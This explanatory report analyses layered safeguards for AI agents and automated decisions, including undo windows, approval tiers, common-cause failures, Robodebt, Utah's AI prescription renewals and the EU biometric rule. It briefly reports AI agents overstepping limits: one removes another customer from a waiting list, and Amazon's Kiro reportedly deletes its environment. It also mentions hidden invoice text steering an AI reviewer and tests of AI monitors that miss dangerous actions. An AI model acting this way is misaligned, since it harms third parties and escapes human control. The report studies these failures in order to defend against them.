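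STRATUS also repaired half of the 18 faults in another test, but that result is less convincing. In eight of them, restarting a program made the simulated fault disappear, and STRATUS took advantage of this. A real fault, such as a wrong setting, would often come back after the restart.

Chen and colleagues prove that a service never ends with a higher severity score than it started with, as long as every undo is exact and only one agent changes the service at a time. They acknowledge that exact undo is still difficult when an action affects something outside the system. The score is also poor at detecting errors that leave the service healthy. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the payment software keeps running and no alert goes off, so a system like STRATUS would not undo the payment.

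Companies already use AI agents to run cloud services, but there is little independent evidence of how well they work. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on such services, notes that every report from live use comes from the operator that built the agent.

Most research on agents that keep information between tasks doesn't address how to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The paper doesn't present its collection as a complete count of the field. The 27 include systems that correct only the agent's own memory, so even fewer can reverse a payment or another outside effect.

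Ding and colleagues point out that an agent has to prepare for a reversal when it acts, by linking each action to the stored information that justified it. Suppose the example company discovers in June that a supplier's account number has been false since April. With those links, the company can find and try to recover every payment that relied on the number, not only the one that raised suspicion.

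### What no window repairs

An undo period doesn't remove the harm people suffer before someone uses it. PocketOS got its data back, but car rental companies had already spent more than a day without their booking records. Restoring the database didn't help any customer who had been turned away because a company couldn't find their reservation.

The harm from disclosing information often can't be repaired either. If an agent emails a password to a stranger, the company can make that password useless by changing it, but it has no similar remedy for a patient's diagnosis.

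A nurse can't take back a dose of medicine. Some overdoses have an antidote, such as naloxone for opioids, but how much time there is to give it depends on the patient's body. A 48-hour undo period in the hospital's software would let staff reverse only the record of the dose. A hold could stop the wrong dose before the nurse gives it, but some patients need their medicine within minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to notice a mistake.

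## How are the safeguards combined, and how much loss remains?

Each safeguard misses some kinds of error almost completely, so organisations use several together. In the table below, "catches" means a safeguard can stop the error before the commit, and "contains" means it limits or reverses the damage.

| Error | Source comparison | Preview | Two-person approval | Limits | Cancellation window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
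| Wrong fact | Catches, if the second record is separate | Misses: it shows the effect, not the facts behind it | Often misses: both people may read the same file | Contain only large losses | Contains, if the person affected hears in time |
| Wrong recipient | Catches, if the account number comes from the supplier or the contract | Misses: a thief's account number looks normal | Catches, if somebody phones the supplier | Contain, with a cap on payments to changed accounts | Often misses: the real supplier may not complain for weeks |
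| Wrong amount | Catches, if the order gives a price | Catches, if it shows the usual amount too | Often catches: an extra zero is visible | Catch anything above the limit | Contains |
| Duplicate | Catches only with a record of past payments | Catches, if it lists past payments | Often misses: the second copy looks correct | Miss: the amount is normal | Contains |
| Nobody requested it | Catches: there is no order | Catches, if the effect differs from the request | Catches, if the approver knows what was requested | Contain, for instance by capping deletions | Contains a deletion, which people notice quickly |

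Few of these entries are based on a measured detection rate. Still, the safeguards clearly protect most against wrong amounts and least against wrong recipients, because almost every check that could expose a false account depends on someone getting the correct account number from another source.

Small side effects can also go undetected by several safeguards. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, describes an AI agent that achieved what its user wanted partly by removing another customer from a waiting list, and the agent couldn't undo the removal. A limit on the number of changes would have allowed the removal because it affected only one person, but a preview listing every changed record would have shown it.

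### How much checking each action gets

Applying every safeguard to every action would be slow and tire the approvers, so organisations sort actions into tiers. Routine reversible actions run automatically, larger ones need one person's approval, and irreversible or very large ones need two people's approval and a hold. At the example company, the agent could correct a note in a supplier's file by itself. A clerk could approve payments of up to $10,000, and larger payments would need a second person's approval and then an overnight hold.

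Published schemes set the boundaries between tiers in different places. Two guidance pages from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, differ slightly. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* covers reliability, and *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* covers security. The UT Austin lecture has five tiers, two of which run automatically.

| Scheme | Runs automatically | Runs, but people know about it | Needs one approval | Needs more |
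|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, reliability | Low-risk, reversible actions | Medium-risk actions | High-risk or irreversible actions | No such tier |
| AWS, security | Reading | No such tier | Low-risk changes | Payments, deletions and outside messages, depending on the company's policy |
| UT Austin | Reading, and reversible changes in the agent's own workspace | Reversible changes to shared systems | Emails, grades and software releases | Deletions and changes to the most important keys |

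A small reversible change would run automatically under AWS's reliability guidance but need a reviewer under its security guidance. The reliability guidance seems more practical for a company with thousands of small changes a day, because people quickly stop reading routine requests. None of the three schemes sets a monetary threshold, so a company has to find its own by comparing what each threshold would cost and save.

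The agent shouldn't choose the tier. AWS's security guidance says that ordinary rules must make the final decision, because if an AI model reads the same invoice as the agent, hidden text could lead the model to classify the payment as low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries (CISA, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it leaves the choice of which actions need approval to the system's designers. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its test for approval, "where the cost of error is high", with the deletion of critical records as one example.

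The rules can also depend on circumstances. AWS suggests signals such as the time of day, request frequency and recent anomalies. A $3,000 payment might normally need one approval but move up a tier if the agent requests it at 3 a.m. for an account that changed the day before.

Reversibility is a poor guide to which tier a change belongs in when the harm comes later. A supplier's old account number is easy to restore, but restoring it doesn't return payments already sent to the new one. A change of bank details therefore belongs in the same tier as the payments it redirects.

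AWS also permits standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead. It recommends tying each approval to a specific command or resource, keeping it revocable, and either excluding riskier actions or periodically asking for confirmation again. Under this advice, the example company could give standing approval for its monthly rent but not for "all payments to existing suppliers".

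### Order, silence and emergencies

Quick automatic checks should come first. Software can confirm that a payment's fields are complete, that the records agree and that the amount is within the limits. Just before the commit, it repeats any checks whose results may be out of date.

Running the automatic comparisons before human review saves little work by itself. They flag about 214 of the example company's 10,000 payments, so a person who reviewed all the others would still do 98% of the work. Most of the saving comes from using the automatic results to decide which payments a person needs to see. If only payments above $10,000 go to a second approver, that person sees about 500 a month.

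The automatic checks also leave the approver with errors that are harder to catch, because they are rarer and probably less obvious. Before the comparison, one in 84 payments above $10,000 is wrong. If the comparison stops half of those errors, one in 168 is wrong. A company should therefore test its approvers with errors that its software misses.

AWS advises giving reviewers the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action. This helps them understand a complicated request, but it also influences their check. For a payment, the approver can work out the amount before reading the agent's explanation.

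An approver may be ill or asleep when a request arrives. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the software falls back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. The UT Austin lecture says that an approver's absence never counts as permission. Blocking a supplier payment rarely costs more than a late fee, but blocking would be a bad default for an urgent medicine.

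During a hold, the payment goes out unless somebody objects. If the company relied only on a hold for its large payments, it would have no protection in a week when nobody read the queue. It should start the hold only after both people have approved the payment.

Unanswered requests also accumulate. At 25 a day, an approver who is away for five working days returns to 125 requests and will be strongly tempted to approve them in bulk. AWS recommends monitoring the queue's length, which would let the company bring in a substitute before the backlog grows that large.

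Sometimes a payment can't wait, for example when a supplier would otherwise stop deliveries that afternoon. Engineers call an emergency override "break-glass". In the UT Austin lecture, using one requires stronger proof of identity, a log and a later review. The example company could let its finance director release a single payment of up to $50,000 to an account it has paid before, while the software notifies another director. The override shouldn't work for new bank details, since a forged invoice can also be marked urgent. If staff use the override every week, it has become an ordinary procedure with only one approver.

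### What remains of the $204,000

The example company can now combine its safeguards. The rates are invented, like the company itself:

- Source comparison catches 14 of the 20 errors. It misses two payments to changed bank details, three tenfold overpayments and one duplicate. The three overpayments might be for orders that gave no fixed price.
- A hard limit of $10,000 sends the three overpayments to a second approver, who stops two. The clerk who authorised them first noticed nothing.
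- A cancellation window recovers half of the remaining loss. If errors surface at the rates assumed earlier for a hold, this takes about 15 hours.

| Error | No safeguards | After comparison | After the limit and second approver | After the cancellation window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details | $24,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Amount ten times too large | $162,000 | $81,000 | $27,000 | $13,500 |
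| Duplicate | $12,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Goods never ordered | $6,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All errors | $204,000 | $90,000 | $36,000 | $18,000 |

For each kind of error, the calculation is

remaining loss = *n* × *L* × *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> × *m*<sub>3</sub>,

where *n* is the number of errors, *L* is the loss on each, and each *m* is the share that gets past one safeguard *after getting past the earlier ones*. For the overpayments, this is 6 × $27,000 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or $13,500.

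Multiplying the safeguards' overall miss rates greatly underestimates the remaining loss. The source comparison misses 30% of all errors, the second approver misses a third of the errors they review, and the cancellation window misses half, which would leave 5% of $204,000, or $10,200. This estimate is too low because the second approver never sees the false accounts or the duplicate, and because the comparison misses half of the expensive errors but only about a fifth of the cheap ones.

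The safeguards cost about $10,000 a month: $1,400 to investigate alarms from the source comparison, $3,400 for the second approver's time at ten minutes a payment, and $5,000 in late fees. Raising the limit to $25,000 would save about $2,900 a month but would let smaller overpayments through.

A safeguard is worth less once others are in place. When the hold was the company's only safeguard, its best length was about 43 hours. Once the other safeguards leave only $36,000 to save, the same formula gives about 22 hours.

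The $18,000 is also an average. If the second approver has a two-in-three chance of stopping each overpayment, all three will go out in about one month in 27, and the loss before cancellation will be $90,000 again.

### When one fault defeats several safeguards

Suppose a fraudster has changed the account numbers in the supplier file that the software checks invoices against. The forged invoices then match the file, so all eight payments to false accounts pass instead of two. The loss before cancellation rises from $36,000 to $54,000.

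If the cancellation window still recovers half, $27,000 remains. But the fraudster may also have changed the suppliers' email addresses, in which case the software would send the payment notices to the fraudster. If the window catches none of the eight, $39,000 remains, more than twice the original estimate.

This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. A company can look for such faults by listing the data, credentials, software and people that each safeguard needs, and marking anything that appears twice:

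| Shared part | What it can defeat | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier file | Account comparison, both approvals and notices to suppliers | Take account and phone numbers from the signed contract |
| Administrator's credential | Limits, approval rules and holds | Require two people to change any of them |
| Payment screen | Both approvals | Have the second approver calculate the amount from the order |
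| AI model | Preparation of the payment and an AI review of it | Compare the figures with ordinary software |

The PocketOS deletion and the Citigroup error each involved a single point of failure. At PocketOS, one credential gave access to both the live database and its backups. At Citigroup, one missing price disabled both a warning and the trader's own check.

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate the effect. Let each safeguard miss a share *m* of errors, and let β be the fraction of those misses that come from a cause all the safeguards share. The share of errors that gets past *k* safeguards is then roughly

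β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *m* and β are both 10%, two safeguards miss 1.8% of errors, compared with 1% if they were independent. Four safeguards still miss 1%, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Adding more can't bring the figure below β*m*, so after the second safeguard, removing the shared cause helps more than adding another. Ten safeguards whose failures are perfectly correlated protect no better than one, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out for AI safety techniques.

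In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards for AI agents, alone and combined, on 1,119 possible actions, 560 of which should be blocked. Two of Anthropic's Claude models, used as safeguards, each missed 10.5% of the 560. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of an action, missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when combined with one of the Claude models, almost exactly what independence predicts.

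Yang expresses such results as a number of independent layers,

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the share that all the safeguards miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two Claude models were worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one model about 2.1.

Adding a model from another company helped less than adding the rules. Three Claude models together failed to stop 32 of the 560 actions. Adding OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stopped 13 of those, while adding the rules stopped 28. This supports combining an AI reviewer with ordinary software instead of another AI. But the rules' developers had tuned or patched them on most of the test cases. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for. Nobody in the test tried to evade the rules either, as a fraudster who knew them would. Yang detected no link between the rules' errors and the models',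 but both missed too few of the same actions to establish that their errors were independent.

The test also shows that a company can easily overestimate a safeguard by counting every action sent to a person as stopped. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those actions count as stopped and 9.8% if they don't. The example company would make the same mistake if it recorded all three overpayments as caught because the limit had stopped them. It would then estimate the loss before cancellation at $9,000, when the actual figure was $36,000 because the second approver released one of the three.

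In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) calculate the factor by which each control reduces the probability of a disaster, then multiply these factors together. They accept this only as an approximation for controls that work separately, and say that overlapping controls must be modelled together. They also count no reduction from a control that the failure never passes through. For example, the company's $10,000 limit would not stop a false payment of $3,000.

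### Layer-of-protection analysis

Companies that store fuel and chemicals have long had to estimate the risk that remains with several safeguards in place. In December 2005, two level instruments failed on a tank at the Buncefield depot in England, and the tank overflowed and the fuel exploded. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed, explains a method called layer-of-protection analysis.

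*Layers of Protection Analysis*, by the process-safety consultancy Primatech, describes a method for analyzing one scenario at a time. The analyst multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each protection layer fails when needed, then compares the result with the frequency the company is willing to tolerate to see whether it needs more protection.

In the British guidance, a worker who does a task once a week and makes a particular error 1% of the time makes it 0.52 times a year. Suppose this error would overfill a tank. An alarm that an operator must respond to fails one time in ten, the best figure the guidance allows for an ordinary alarm, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows

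0.52 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00052 times a year,

or about once in 1,900 years. But if the alarm and the shut-off use the same level sensor, they count as one layer. Primatech suggests using the less reliable of the two to be cautious, which gives one overflow in about 19 years.

The guidance counts a safeguard as a layer only if it meets three conditions:

- It must be *effective*, which means that it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A message that a supplier's bank details have changed isn't a layer unless somebody reads it, knows to call the supplier and can stop the payment.
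- It must be *independent* of the other layers and of whatever caused the problem. In the simplest version of the method, a clerk who accepted a forged letter can't count as the person who will notice the fraud during the hold.
- It must be *auditable*, so that the company can test whether it still works.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) also lists access security and management of change among the core attributes of a protection layer. A spending limit that the agent's developers can edit would lack access security.

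*Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* explains that giving a partly dependent layer no credit can overstate the risk, while treating it as independent can understate it. The paper uses event trees to calculate each possible case separately, as the example company could do for its supplier file. If the file is corrupted in one month out of ten, the average remaining loss is 0.9 × $18,000 + 0.1 × $39,000, or $20,100. That is slightly above the original estimate, but it assumes that a fraudster who controls the file submits just eight invoices. If the fraudster submitted more, the cap of $60,000 a day on payments to changed accounts would matter more, provided the fraudster couldn't also erase the record of the changes.

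Even specialists often get the independence condition wrong. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven analyses from British fuel depots in detail. Some treated dependencies inconsistently, and some split a cause into parts and assumed the parts were independent, which could make the estimated frequency unrealistically low. Most used some data that were unsuitable or very uncertain. Only one tested how a wrong assumption would change the result, and it varied a single number. The review relied on the companies' submissions, without site checks, so it couldn't establish how far the estimates were from the truth.

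For the example company, if the second approver stopped none of the three overpayments, $45,000 would remain after cancellation instead of $18,000. If they stopped all three, only $4,500 would remain. If the comparison missed four of the eight false accounts instead of two, the loss would rise only to $21,000. The company therefore most needs to measure the second approver's detection rate.

### Do more layers make people less careful?

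People may take less care when they know somebody else will check their work. The British fuel-storage guidance warns of this, and Watson and Sides found it among nuclear workers. Primatech adds that unnecessary safeguards distract people from the important ones and make a system more complicated, which can create new hazards.

At the example company, the clerks who investigate alarms from the record-comparison software might become careless. If they dismissed half of the real alarms because they knew that a second approver and a hold would follow, the loss before cancellation would rise from $36,000 to $66,000. That increase would offset more than half of the $54,000 the second approver had saved. If the clerks dismissed every alarm, the loss would be $96,000, more than the $90,000 it would have been with careful clerks and no second approver.

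The objection is serious, although the clerks would have to become almost totally careless before adding a second approver did more harm than good. Their carelessness does so much damage because the second approver sees only large payments and can't catch the false accounts and duplicates that the clerks let through. Telling the clerks which errors nobody else will check for should help. Giving each person feedback on their own results should also help, since it removed the loss of effort in Cymek's monitoring experiment.

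Watson and Sides recommend that checkers know which error they are meant to catch, and that an independent check take place at a different time and location with different information. Under the fuel-storage guidance, a company should claim no benefit from a check unless it can give a good reason why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed.

A company can also use the question to find layers it can remove. Yang found that extra rules for cloud services reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but stopped nothing that a group of three AI models had missed, so the whole system was no safer. The example company can look for such layers by planting test errors and recording which safeguards catch each one. It should include very large and unusual errors, because a limit that blocks nothing in a normal month may be the only safeguard that stops a $3 million payment.

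## How are they combined in public benefits, medicine, software and biometric identification?

When the example company's safeguards fail, it loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to find out why. In public benefits and medicine, errors mostly hurt people outside the organisation. Those people may be unable to check the decision, so it matters a great deal who has to prove what before the decision takes effect.

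### Public benefits: the Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, Australia used a scheme called Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Robodebt used a fixed formula and no AI, but an AI agent could easily make the same mistake. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to cover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator.

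Software proposed each debt. It compared the annual income in a person's tax records with the income the person had reported to the department each fortnight. If the two didn't match, the department wrote to ask the person for an explanation. If the person didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

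Suppose a benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100. Someone is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Their annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The benefit at that income would be only A$50, so the formula produces an overpayment of A$450 for each of the first 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even though the person owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with a steady income, but many people claim benefits because their income has just changed.

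The tax record covered the whole year, but a person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight. The scheme therefore only looked like a source comparison, even though the tax figures were genuine and came from a separate source. A second record can confirm a fact only if it describes the same quantity over the same period.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's conclusion that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

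*Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the commission's report, Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

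The scheme had safeguards. The letters gave people a chance to object, staff were supposed to exempt vulnerable people or give them more help, and anyone could appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how each failed. Some people couldn't respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The markers on file that identified people as vulnerable often lapsed. A tribunal rejected income averaging in many appeals, but the scheme continued.

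The appeals failed as a safeguard because each one could cancel only one debt, while the formula kept making the same error for everybody else. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. A cumulative limit on lost appeals could have shortened this delay, for example by requiring the department to suspend the formula once the tribunal had overturned 20 debts for the same reason.

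### What US law requires before a benefit is cut

The US Privacy Act puts the checks before the decision. It applies to matching programs, which are computerised comparisons of records that agencies use, among other things, to check who is entitled to federal benefits or to recover payments. Under subsection (p) of the Act, available from GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, an agency can't suspend, end or reduce somebody's benefit because of a match until it has taken these steps:

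1. It has independently verified the information.
2. It has sent the person a notice of its findings and of their opportunity to contest them.
3. The time for a response has run out. This is the period that the benefit program's own rules set, or 30 days after the notice if they set none.

The same steps apply to any other "adverse action", which would include demanding repayment. They bind state agencies that take part in a matching program as well as federal ones.

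The law defines verification as investigating and confirming the specific information the agency relies on. Where applicable, this includes the amount of the income or asset, whether the person really had access to it for their own use, and "the period or periods when the individual actually had" it. Dividing an annual figure by 26 doesn't confirm when a person had the income, so the Robodebt formula would have failed this requirement. The access condition protects, for instance, a woman whose name is on her elderly mother's bank account but who never uses the money.

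| | Robodebt | US Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must produce the evidence | The recipient | The agency |
| Period that the evidence must cover | A whole year, spread evenly | The time when the person actually had the income |
| If the person doesn't reply | The formula produces a debt | The agency can act, but only on information it has verified |

The law has three main kinds of exception. An agency's Data Integrity Board, a group of its senior officials, can waive the verification if the information covers only people's identities and the benefits another agency has paid them, and there is high confidence that it is accurate. Income records don't qualify. Even with a waiver, the agency must still send the notice and wait. An agency can also act before the waiting period ends if it determines that the delay may threaten public health or safety.

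Some comparisons don't count as matching programs under the Act. The Department of Justice's copy lists, among others, those that gather evidence against a named person after a specific investigation has begun, and several that use tax data, such as for tax administration or to intercept tax refunds.

The law requires the agency to confirm the facts but doesn't require a second official to do it, so the safeguard is source comparison. An official who only reopens the same tax record hasn't confirmed the facts. Agencies may also neglect the rule, as nurses at the hospital in Sydney neglected its policy on independent checks.

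### Medicine: prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the process. A patient confirms that they live in Utah, chooses from about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, answers a few questions and pays $4. The AI then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

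Hard limits are the first safeguard in Utah's AI prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the system only to renew medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle addictive drugs. The list of eligible medicines also excludes pain medicines, ADHD medicines and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The 90-day maximum limits how long one mistaken renewal can continue.

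A physician's review comes next, and it becomes weaker in stages:

| Phase | Renewals | When a physician reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Afterwards |
| Three | All later ones | When the system's own rules call for it |

Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes phase one as the first 250 patients in the whole program, while Becker's Hospital Review and Nonalgorithmic report 250 for each group of medicines. Under the second reading, physicians would review 5,000 renewals in advance if the 190 medicines fell into 20 groups.

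The last check is at the pharmacy. Healthesystems reports that pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. A pharmacist who knows the patient's other medicines has a separate record to compare with the renewal, so this may be a better check than it seems.

Moving from phase one to phase two makes approval more like a cancellation window. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that a prescription is almost always waiting at the pharmacy within 30 minutes. If a physician objects the next day, somebody can still phone a patient who has a week of tablets left, but a patient who had run out may already have taken the first dose.

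#### What the first results show

TechTarget reports that, in Utah's early data, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They were also primed by seeing the AI's recommendation first, so the 91% figure may be too favourable.

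If the physicians went on disagreeing with 9% of recommendations in phase two, about 90 of the 1,000 renewals would go to a pharmacy before anyone objected. A disagreement does not always mean danger, since a physician may simply prefer a shorter renewal. Nonalgorithmic cites later figures, which reporters obtained from the state, showing 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns in 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, or about 2% if they reviewed roughly 600.

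Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state. Even if phase one's 250 renewals contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n* when no errors occur in *n* cases. With no errors in the 1,250 renewals of the first two phases, the limit would be about 0.24%.

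#### Records the system may not see

The main weakness is probably the source comparison. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests to be used safely. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see patients' laboratory results or physicians' notes. Without a test result, the system can't use it to decide that a case should go to a physician. A reviewing physician who works from the same answers would also lack the result, so the second check could miss the same problem.

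In April, Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend its AI prescription program. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the board hadn't been consulted and that some members considered the program unlicensed medical practice. The state refused, saying the program met the normal standard of care because a physician was reviewing every decision. That was a reasonable answer for phase one, but it no longer applies once physicians review renewals after they are issued.

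Not all outsiders share the board's view. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published by *JAMA Health Forum*, calls the pilot a measured step and its safeguards meaningful. Error counts also leave out the program's benefit to patients who can't get an appointment and may otherwise go without their medicine. A fair comparison would include the harm from missed renewals.

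It is less clear who is responsible for a mistake. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article points out that responsibility is divided among the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but in its terms of service it caps damages and denies having a physician–patient relationship with its users.

Utah is expanding its experiments. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers pilots by three more companies, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the pilots extend to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The outside evaluators are welcome because the first results came from the company being tested.

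### Software: who signs off on AI-assisted changes

In software, an engineer usually proposes a change that an AI tool helped to write. Automated tests check the change, another engineer may review it, and the company then releases it to the live system.

In March 2026, Amazon's online store went down for nearly six hours after what the company called an erroneous "software code deployment". *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, then told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, a briefing linked AI-assisted changes to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers.

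Amazon disputes this account. It told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a regular weekly review, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved code written by AI, and that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. So the best-known example of such a rule may not exist, or may have been narrower than the reports suggest. Some of the disagreement could be about wording, since a faulty change that an engineer writes after bad advice from an AI tool is AI-assisted but not written by AI.

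A similar dispute concerns Amazon's cloud-computing business. Tech Brew (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 by deleting and recreating part of the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed people, not AI. Both explanations may be partly true, because an agent can delete only what somebody has given it permission to delete. The cause matters less for choosing a safeguard than the fact that nothing stopped the deletion before it took effect.

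Senior approval is a better use of a second person than repeating the first person's check, because a senior engineer may know about a connection between two systems that a junior colleague and the AI have both missed. However, the senior engineer may not have enough time. If eight engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a day, one senior engineer has 40 to review, which takes almost seven hours at ten minutes each. The senior engineer will have to skim some of them or delay the team, and AI tools tend to increase the number of changes. Even with enough time, the senior engineer could miss hidden errors, as people often did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

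A company could require senior approval based on what a change affects, rather than on whether an AI helped make it. For example, it could require approval for a change to the checkout but not for a new button colour. Engineers then couldn't avoid the requirement by not mentioning the AI.

### Gradual release

Gradual release can work even if nobody spots the error in the code. The company gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and compares it with the old version, which everyone else still uses. If the new version fails more often, software switches those users back. If it works well, the company extends it to 10%, then half, then everyone. Starting with few users limits the damage, and keeping the old version ready to run provides an undo period.

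Suppose an online shop takes 100,000 orders an hour, of which 1% normally fail. A faulty new version makes 21% fail, and staff need half an hour to notice and switch back. The shop loses 10,000 extra orders if every customer has the new version, but only 100 if 1% of customers have it.

Small faults take longer to find. If *p* is the normal failure rate and *d* is the increase, the number of orders needed to distinguish the increase from chance is roughly

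*n* = 9*p* / *d*².

An increase from 1% to 2% shows up after about 900 orders, when it is three times as large as the typical random variation. With 1% of customers, that takes less than an hour. An increase from 1% to 1.1% needs 90,000 orders, which would take 90 hours with 1% of customers but nine hours with 10%. This is one reason to extend the release in steps instead of leaving it at 1% of customers.

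By the time the smaller fault becomes visible, about 90 extra orders have failed. That number is the same whatever share of customers gets the release, because a wider release causes failures faster but also reveals the fault sooner. Gradual release therefore prevents the most failures when the fault is serious and people need time to react.

It also gives little protection when users share something the new version can damage. If the version writes wrong prices into the shop's shared database, everybody sees them, even if only 1% of customers triggered the error. Switching back to the old program leaves the wrong prices in the database, so the company needs a saved copy or a record of each change to correct them. Some faults also don't raise the failure rate. An order that goes through at a tenth of the right price counts as a success unless the software also monitors the average price.

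A deletion like the one that reportedly caused the 13-hour outage bypasses gradual release because the agent acts directly on the servers. It needs a separate safeguard, such as approval by a second person or a delay before the deletion becomes permanent. A company can also divide its servers into groups and give the agent access to only one at a time.

### Biometric identification: two people must confirm a match

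A remote biometric identification system compares biometric data, such as a face on camera, with a database and proposes who the person is. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act bars the organisation using the system from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that somebody is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face.

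The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the rule may not apply where an error would do the most harm. It would still cover, for instance, a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out banned fans.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this rule, along with the other requirements for this group of high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready, so companies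 shouldn't count on another delay.

#### Are the two people independent?

The Act requires the two people to verify the match "separately", but it doesn't require hiding the first person's answer from the second, or the system's answer from either of them. One of the Act's explanatory recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. That operator has already seen the match. An organisation could probably comply by having two colleagues look at the same screen one after the other and click "confirm".

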